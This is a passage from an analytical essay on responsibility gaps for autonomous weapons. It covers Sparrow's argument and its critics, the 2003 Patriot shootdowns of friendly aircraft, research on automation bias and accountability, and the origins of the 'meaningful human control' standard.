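Sparrow defends the requirement that someone be responsible mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that killing people without anyone being answerable treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The requirement also has a practical purpose, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for a death, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes this typical.

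The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its original program did little to determine. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The obvious comparison for the commander's responsibility is long-range artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons but not for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer could then be punished for a decision the officer did not make.

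Sparrow holds that only a being that can be punished can be morally responsible, and that punishment must involve suffering. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling, so that they would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. A robot that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a moral person in danger.

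The philosopher Daniel Tigard replies that people can still impose sanctions on a machine by restricting its use or rewriting its code. These measures may prevent another bombing, but they are *ex ante* control over the next mission, like the inspectorate's decision to ground the munition. The premise about the machine seems to hold, at least for machines that do not suffer.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He writes that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions that other modern long-range weapons don't, so the munition that struck the ambulance falls outside his argument. The aircraft in his example can form and revise its own "beliefs" and "values", which brings it much closer to what Castelfranchi calls motivational autonomy. Sparrow thinks such machines would be in the same position as child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that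 their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to be responsible for what they do.

### Whether the commander accepted the risk

The comparison with child soldiers may count against Sparrow. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda. They see no responsibility gap in this case, because Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings. It is negligent to give people dangerous tools they lack the competence to use, and the negligent are responsible for the outcome. Someone who hands a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is responsible for the same reason.

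Simpson and Müller accept that a responsibility gap can arise in other cases. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a toddler. If their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for the death. But nobody had armed the boys and sent them out to kill, the way a commander does with an autonomous weapon.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise think that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians. On this view, Matthias's "different point" is the main one, because the commander chose to launch a system that might bomb the column, even without choosing the bombing itself.

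Sparrow anticipates part of this reply. He finds it odd to treat the autonomy of a "smart" weapon as mere unpredictability, when armed forces want such weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than shells. He also thinks that blaming the officer regardless, to avoid an injustice to the enemy, would risk treating the officer unjustly.

The strength of this answer depends on what the commander knew. If tests had shown that the aircraft sometimes attacked people who were surrendering, launching it near enemy troops was reckless, and the commander deserves blame for a decision that was fully under the commander's control. If tests had shown that it respected surrender more reliably than human pilots do, the commander may well be blameless, but then the bombing looks like one of the rare disasters for which Sparrow makes an exception. His conclusion requires that deaths for which no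 one is responsible be typical of the weapon. A defender could say that they are, because a commander who doesn't choose the targets isn't responsible for the lawful deaths either. That is hard to accept, because the commander launched the aircraft to kill enemy soldiers.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, puts this point as a dilemma. Either the weapon is a moral agent and is responsible for the deaths, or it is not, and the deaths are the responsibility of the people involved or a genuine accident, like any other malfunction. Sparrow would say there is a third option, because a child is neither a full moral agent nor a mere tool. This is true of children, but as the Kony example shows, it does not excuse the adults who arm them.

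### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility one at a time. In an endnote, he admits that this is an oversimplification, because others can share some responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for example by assisting it or creating the circumstances in which it acts. He maintains that the agent is still the author of the act, and that this prevents others from being responsible for the act itself. But his first premise requires only that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths. It isn't obvious why responsibility for bringing them about, shared among a commander, a designer and a testing authority, would fail to meet this requirement.

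An organisation might also be responsible as a whole. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and has the control needed to choose between them. An air force that read the test reports and could have refused to buy the aircraft seems to meet all three conditions. If so, the premise that there is no other candidate for responsibility is false.

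Sparrow's defenders could answer that an air force is no easier to punish than a robot. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply Peter Asaro's phrase "no soul to blame and no body to kick" to bureaucracies and corporations, which they regard as a source of gaps in blame. The judges at Nuremberg also insisted that individuals, not abstract entities, commit crimes against international law. Collective responsibility therefore works better as a basis for compensation, apology and reform than as a substitute for individual guilt. Whether those remedies are enough depends on what Sparrow's first premise requires.

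*A Moral Bind?* (2023) discusses another proposal for addressing the responsibility gap, which Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made in 2022. Armed forces could use an autonomous weapon only if a person accepted responsibility in advance for actions of the weapon that nobody could have predicted or intended. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit" because the person hopes that no such action will occur but agrees to be held responsible if it does. *A Moral Bind?* sets conditions, including that the person must understand the basis on which the weapon acts and that there must be audits and remedies for mistakes.

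A commander can promise beforehand to answer questions, resign or pay compensation, but it is less clear that a promise can make someone deserve blame for a decision they neither made nor foresaw. Oimann and Tollon trace disagreements about the gap to an older question in the theory of responsibility, roughly whether being responsible comes before the practice of holding people responsible or the other way round. If the practice comes first, a well-established custom of accepting blame in advance might be enough to make the blame fitting; otherwise, the commander who takes the gambit has only volunteered for blame they don't deserve.

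Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, so it would not make Sparrow's aircraft acceptable. But they classify weapons by purpose rather than effect, so a munition meant to destroy radars could count as non-lethal. A commander who took the gambit before launching such a munition would have agreed to bear responsibility for the ambulance.

### Whether the gap is wider than for bridges, shells and soldiers

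In their second argument, Simpson and Müller accept that robots will sometimes kill people without anyone being to blame, but deny that this is special. They give the example of a bridge, which engineers must build to a required degree of reliability (its "tolerance level"). An official inspects it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If it collapses under a seven-tonne truck when the limit is five, the driver is responsible. If there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the kind of rain expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, nobody is to blame, because the money needed for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

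Weapons could work in the same way. Regulators would set a tolerance level for attacks on civilians, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapons only under permitted conditions. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths, and nobody would be to blame for the rest. Matthias had dismissed statistical guarantees as an answer to the question of responsibility, but Simpson and Müller argue that an acceptable failure rate makes it fair to blame nobody for a particular failure.

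Much then depends on what makes a failure rate acceptable, which for Simpson and Müller is not only a matter of minimising deaths. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which gives 1 + 10 = 11 expected deaths. The second policy saves more lives, but the million people whose risk has risen fivefold have a strong complaint.

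Robots would be objectionable in the same way if they protected one side's soldiers by increasing the danger to civilians on the other side. Simpson and Müller require that a force that includes robots expose those civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. If a weapon meets both conditions, the civilians are better off, although the soldiers who stay at home gain more. In 2015, Simpson and Müller expected some weapons, such as ones that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery, to meet these conditions within a decade.

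Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it needs to prove, because nobody has settled what reasonable care would be for systems that learn. They also worry that "as low as technologically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, who may sincerely believe they did all anyone could expect. Courts have tended to stop relying exclusively on professional opinion in medical negligence cases for similar reasons. The first criticism seems stronger than the second, since Simpson and Müller want public authorities to set the standard and license the weapons.

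A defender of Sparrow could also object that a fair distribution of risk does not answer a complaint about respect. Sparrow himself moved in this direction in *Robots and respect* (2016), which reassesses the case against autonomous weapons. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), describes his objection as the claim that these weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect, and considers this contrast with accepted weapons illusory. Simpson and Müller make a similar point about artillery, which kills large numbers of people indirectly and no longer strikes anyone as especially disrespectful. This is a good reason to doubt that robots are unique, but people may have become used to artillery without it becoming any more respectful.

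The comparison with human subordinates is more favourable to Sparrow. When a human pilot bombs surrendering soldiers, a court can normally try the pilot. When Sparrow's autonomous aircraft does the same, nobody stands trial in the pilot's place. Patrick Taylor Smith argued in 2019 that gaps also exist with human soldiers, who sometimes do things that their commanders neither ordered nor could have anticipated. But a court can normally try those soldiers themselves, so a gap opens only in unusual cases, such as when the soldier was insane.

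The critics' argument is strong if autonomous weapons are like shells that sometimes miss, but Sparrow's is stronger if they are like soldiers who sometimes disobey. The radar-hunting munition is much more like a shell. A weapon that weighed the drawbacks of taking prisoners would be more like a soldier, though a commander who knew it might do so would have had a strong reason not to launch it.

### Four gaps instead of one

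Most of this dispute concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is at least four connected problems, which have different causes and do not all require a machine that learns.

A *culpability gap* arises when a system is so hard to predict or control that everyone involved has a legitimate excuse for the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is an avoidable crash with an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented. The gap matters partly because people who can expect to be excused have less incentive to be careful.

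In a *moral accountability gap*, people become less able to explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system, for example, may be unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient. The duty to explain oneself is looser than accountability in Bovens's sense, because a patient or friend who asks for an explanation need not have any power to impose consequences.

The *public accountability gap* does use Bovens's definition. In this gap, citizens cannot get an explanation of official decisions because discretion has moved from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms and whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

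The *active responsibility gap* concerns forward-looking responsibility. People who design or use a system may not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, soldiers who know the law may still use a new weapon illegally because they were poorly trained or could not resist pressure from their superiors.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" who saw only the culpability gap and thought it intractable. That is broadly right about their arguments but a little unfair to their concerns. Matthias mentions that responsibility can mean being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs, and Sparrow is asking for an account when he claims that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible, and for what reasons.

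### Owing an account when nobody is to blame

Suppose the facts are as favourable to Sparrow's argument as possible. The aircraft passed demanding tests, the commander used it only in the permitted conditions, and no one was negligent. If the argument succeeds, there is a culpability gap, and no individual deserves punishment for bombing the column.

Even if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths, some people may still owe an account of them. An inquiry could require the commander to explain why the aircraft was flying where enemy soldiers were likely to surrender, what the commander knew about its behaviour, and whether anyone could have recalled it. This would meet van de Poel's conditions, because the order to launch contributed to the deaths and the bombing of men who had laid down their arms is ample reason to suspect wrongdoing. A parliament could ask the minister why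 the state bought the aircraft, and the designers could explain how its software weighed the burden of guarding prisoners.

The commander can justify the launch, but nobody can justify the decision to bomb the column as their own. Investigators might recover the aircraft's calculations and report them to the families, who would then learn why the men died but would not meet anyone who had chosen to kill them. If the calculations are unreadable, or the manufacturer keeps them secret, the families will not learn even that, and there will be an accountability gap as well as a culpability gap.

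The plausibility of Sparrow's first premise therefore depends on what he means by responsibility. The premise is too strong if respect for the enemy requires somebody to be guilty whenever a weapon kills wrongly, because it would then also condemn weapons that occasionally malfunction through nobody's fault. It is much more plausible if somebody must be obliged and able to answer for each death, but armed forces can often meet that requirement by deciding before launch who will answer, and to whom. Some relatives will still want a culprit, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note, following John Danaher, that this desire can lead people to look for a scapegoat.

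An accountability gap can also exist without a culpability gap. Suppose the tests had gone badly, and the commander knew this but launched the aircraft anyway. The commander deserves blame, so Sparrow's argument does not apply. But if the test reports are classified, no inquiry meets, and the ministry refuses to comment, the families will not find out that the commander was to blame.

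## The Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries killed three airmen when they shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Several official bodies investigated and published at least a summary of their findings, so the families learned far more than those in Sparrow's example would if the ministry refused to comment.

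Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and a crew supervises from a control station. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot is therefore an autonomous weapon system in automatic mode, even with a crew at the console, but not in semi-automatic mode.

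Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had long distrusted its automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more objects and they are harder to tell apart. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. The guidance changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception.

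### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry found. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

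The Patriot's computer classified an object as a hostile missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to identification queries. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

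The Tornado did not reply because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. The cockpit instruments did not necessarily show such failures, and the Patriot's computer could not easily distinguish a friendly aircraft with broken equipment from an enemy one. The battery was also using only the encrypted form of the query. It had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and the board concluded that this had made the accident more likely.

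Nobody outside the battery was in a good position to correct the mistake. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. The board calls this "autonomous" operation because the battery was working apart from its headquarters; the term does not describe how much the machine did without its crew.

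### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The command centre also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front line, reported a missile too and concluded that it was itself one of the targets. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, saying that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre then ordered the launch of two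 interceptors.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre meant that order only as preparation when he said, "Bring your launchers to ready". He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The official wording quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", fits this account at least as well as it fits a deliberate order to fire.

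The two accounts also differ on what the operators were looking at. Central Command found that they had mistaken the jet for a missile, but did not explain how. Hawley writes that there was no missile, and that electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the missile's supposed position, and detected the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley is right, the operators never misidentified the jet, because they were not looking at it. The second report may also have been much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed, since interference could have produced both tracks.

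### What the crews could stop

People had formal control in both shootdowns. In the RAF board's account, the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado and had about a minute to decide. If so, Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon on that occasion, because the software proposed a target and humans approved it. But Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. If the battery that hit the Tornado was in that mode, the crew had about a minute to stop the launch rather than to order it, so they could have prevented it in either case.

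The crew's effective control was much weaker, mainly because they lacked information rather than time. They had a minute, far longer than the split second that worries Boutin. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But they had no way of knowing that, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. In van de Poel's terms, they owed an account of the launch but had a good excuse, because their ignorance was mostly not their fault.

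The tactical director on 2 April had even less opportunity to intervene. Hawley's main criticism of the automatic mode is that it gives operators few ways to influence an engagement once it is under way. Standby was an improvised way to prevent firing, and it worked only if everyone remembered what would happen when it was lifted. An operator could still abort a missile in flight, but only if someone realised within seconds that the target was false.

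The crews also trusted the symbol on the screen more than they should have. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. When friendly aircraft so outnumber missiles, even a very accurate classifier can be a poor guide. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile. It will then raise about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles, and a crew that sees the symbol will have only an even chance of facing an enemy. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, nearly one in five, shot down friendly aircraft, even though this amounted to only two losses in 41,000 flights.

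The Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage. It thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which did not happen, and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that some automation is necessary, because operators could not cope with a large missile salvo if they insisted on approving every shot.

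Hawley doubts that a human presence guarantees much. The US requirement of "positive human control", a forerunner of later standards for sufficient control, never had a clear definition and in practice could mean little more than a "warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses the Patriot shootdowns alongside those of three airliners and finds challenges inherent in how people and these systems work together.

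Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and proposes certifying weapons before the government awards a contract. Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode supports this argument, but much else about the system does not. The missing codes, the absent communications equipment and the choice of mode were matters for commanders in the field. Those commanders changed the launch procedure within days, although the change did not prevent the shootdown of the F/A-18.

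### Who answered, and to whom

The RAF board of inquiry drew on the widest range of evidence about the Tornado's loss. It examined the wreckage and flight recorder, read witness statements from British and American personnel, and exchanged information with the US Army's investigators. It found eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its identification procedures. The other three were the Tornado's faulty equipment, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without working identification equipment.

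The board made 12 recommendations, and the RAF commander who reviewed its work added more, including a check of each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. Britain could order those changes itself but could not order changes to Patriot, so the board recommended sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on the American response. The board could judge the people responsible for Patriot but could not impose consequences on them.

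The inquiry took a year. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee attributes the delay to a technical study of the identification equipment and difficulty getting American data in a usable format. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the House of Commons in a written statement in May 2004 that, as with most aircraft accidents, "no single cause was to blame". A written statement gives members of parliament information but no immediate chance to ask questions, so by Bovens's definition it was at most the start of an account.

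The same month, US Central Command published its finding that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedures and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Its officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, which was one of the RAF board's eight factors and the most convenient one for the US Army.

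The families of the Tornado's crew waited until October 2006 for an inquest. The Oxfordshire coroner's office, which handled most British deaths in Iraq, had 70 inquests outstanding that summer. The coroner, Andrew Walker, found the deaths "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). He criticised the decision to put the battery so close to a busy flight path and thought its crew inadequately trained. The Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'* quotes him as blaming "glaring failures". The RAF board had called the battery's crew fully trained. The board and the coroner could both be right if the crew had completed the training the Army required but that training was inadequate.

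Walker said that he could only state that the deaths should not have happened. An English inquest establishes facts and does not decide civil or criminal liability. He also had little power over American witnesses. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, describes two other inquests he held into killings by US forces, those of the journalist Terry Lloyd and Lance Corporal Matty Hull. The United States refused to send the personnel involved to either. In the Lloyd case, Walker ruled the American written evidence inadmissible because he could not question the witnesses who had given it. US officials worried about setting a precedent and exposing their personnel to civil claims. An inquest of this kind can strongly criticise what happened, but it depends on an ally's willingness to provide evidence.

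The family of the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, waited more than 20 months for Central Command's findings, partly because its commander had ordered a review of them. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended officially reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Both statements could be true if Central Command rejected the recommendation. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the operators responsible or want anyone punished.

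The Defense Science Board instead examined whether the Army could build the lessons of 2003 into later versions of Patriot. Between August 2003 and June 2004, it heard from the Army's Patriot programme office, the military investigators and Raytheon, the system's manufacturer, among others. It concluded that the American identification equipment had "performed very poorly" and that the air defence systems shared too little information with each other. Exercises had revealed the same weakness in the identification equipment many times, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The Board could only advise, and it published just a summary of its report, so its work was closer to oversight than to accountability.

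Some of the more effective responses to the shootdowns did not depend on anyone accounting for them. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and in 2017 it still had to approve every launch. This strict *ex ante* control was hardly practical against ballistic missiles, but Iraq fired no more of them. The Army also added checks to the chain of decisions before a launch and began to teach crews how to query the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests.

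In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode. He also argued the point, unsuccessfully, with the people who developed the system and its training. After the war, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". The people who ignored such warnings seem never to have had to justify doing so; the published findings identify no one who had to.

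### Where the blame went

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) suggests that blame for accidents with automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", an operator with limited control bears the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

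One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the reactor, when it was draining away. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, a valve had jammed open, and managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks. Elish argues that attention to the operators' mistakes hid those of the designers, managers and regulators.

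The Patriot inquiries mostly did not blame the operators, and the operators were not punished. Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado, and both the RAF board and the Defense Science Board mainly criticized software, doctrine, training and communications.

The recommended reprimand fits Elish's claim better. By Hawley's account, the tactical director meant only to prepare for a launch, but his order set one off, and the Army board faulted him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the Patriot crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he considered the board's reasoning obvious hindsight bias. Press coverage also fit the claim to some extent. The first sentence of the Washington Post article attributes the loss of the F/A-18 to operators who mistook it for a missile, and the article does not mention that the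 radars might have produced a false track.

A more recent shootdown is a better example. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy jet from its own carrier group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that investigators placed significant blame on the ship's commanding officer and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, and the ship's watch team did not understand the plan for that night's flights. The officer may well have deserved the criticism, since there was no mechanical failure, but other people had created most of the conditions behind his decision.

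The Patriot cases do not refute Elish, who says only that operators can become a moral crumple zone. But they do suggest that responsibility will not necessarily move to anyone else when the operator is spared. When an inquiry lists eight contributory factors and names nobody who had a duty to prevent any of them, the problem of many hands replaces the crumple zone. That is fairer to the crew, but it puts no more pressure on the people who set the classification criteria or designed the training.

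### Whether having to answer improves supervision

If the crews had expected to justify their decisions in detail, they might have supervised the machine more carefully. But Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can itself weaken its users' sense of moral agency, particularly when they see it as a legitimate authority. Cummings calls the resulting psychological distance a "moral buffer". A moral buffer affects how responsible operators feel before they act, whereas a moral crumple zone affects how much others blame them afterwards.

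Psychologists have mostly approached the question through automation bias, which can lead people to make errors of omission or commission. In an omission error, they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. Both Patriot shootdowns look like commission errors, though not pure ones, because the crews had little other evidence to check. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, looks for the causes of the bias in users, technical design and organisations. The organisation was an obvious cause in 2003, because the Army had taught its crews to trust the machine.

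In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured the size of the effect. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, in a simulated flying task. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

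Students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, averaging about 89 against 84 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while the others missed only 0.18. They also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Excessive faith in the aid does not explain this, because the students put its reliability at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. They knew the aid was fallible and could check it, but they relied on it anyway. This is discouraging for the US Army, because Hawley considers accepting that Patriot can be wrong to be perhaps the Army's most important change after 2003.

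The best-known experiment on accountability as a remedy for automation bias is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). Students did a similar simulated task, and the experimenters varied what each student was accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for narrower aspects of the task, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes surprisingly little research on how it works between people and machines.

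Results with professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator with a modern automated cockpit and made some of them more accountable than others, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Looking at the results afterwards, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. An earlier series of studies, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues' *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), also describes its results in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable. The finding about pilots is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. A plausible explanation for the difference from the students is that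 professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instructions add little.

How much people rely on automation depends on their knowledge as well as their motivation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a human or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public rather than soldiers, and the experiment did not test accountability. Still, the results fit Hawley's view that short training can leave crews familiar with a machine but unable to tell when it is wrong.

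On this evidence, accountability helps most when people must answer for the quality of their judgement and accept this as part of their job. Telling professionals they will be evaluated does little, and making people answer mainly for speed may not help at all. Before 2003, the US Army's approach came close to the least useful of these. According to Hawley, it assessed Patriot crews largely on how well they carried out rote drills, and a crew that fired promptly at a symbol that met every criterion would have done well. Better accountability for crews would still have had a limited effect on the night of 22 March, because without the unencrypted codes or a proper link to headquarters, even a crew that expected to justify every launch would have had very little to check the symbol against.

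## Meaningful human control and the US directive on autonomous weapons

Patriot had people at its consoles in 2003, as American policy required, but both aircraft were still shot down. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have since tried to specify what people must know and be able to do for the use of a weapon to be acceptable. The best-known standard is "meaningful human control". The United States rejects that phrase and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" instead. Both standards mainly concern what happens before and during an attack, and for the most part, meeting them would not oblige anyone to explain a bad strike afterwards.

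### From Article 36 to Horowitz and Scharre

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, it introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy, and by 2014 the idea was a central theme of the UN talks in Geneva. The group argued that almost everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. It also argued that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack, and it included the word "meaningful" to rule out such cases.

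Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over every individual attack. This control had three requirements: the people behind the attack must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those people must be accountable for the outcome. Whether an attack meets these requirements depends partly on what counts as an individual attack. The launch was the required action if the radar-hunting munition's whole 40-minute flight was one attack, but nobody took such an action if the attack began when the munition dived at the ambulance.

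In 2015, the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. And the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give people effective control over it. Horowitz and Scharre warned against an idealised standard. Soldiers have long fired at targets they could not see, and a definition that ruled out most existing weapons would not help identify the new ones that raise concern.

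The commander in the ambulance case made a conscious decision to launch, but it was informed only if the commander knew that the munition recognised radars by their emissions alone and that other vehicles in the area might emit similar signals. If the designer never tested the software on civilian transmitters, the third component was missing regardless of what the commander knew.

Article 36 had made accountability a requirement. Horowitz and Scharre instead expected it to follow from the other requirements, because commanders who decide consciously and with enough information remain legally accountable for what they do. Such commanders could account for their decisions in court, but a court may never hear the case. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Musco Eklund to list four elements that definitions of meaningful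 human control tend to share: training and clear information, the means and time to intervene, a predictable and well-tested system, and an accountability framework for the weapon's whole life cycle. The first three do not ensure that an armed force will hold an inquiry.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account of meaningful human control in 2018. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control to systems made up of people and machines, as Liu and Xu describe.

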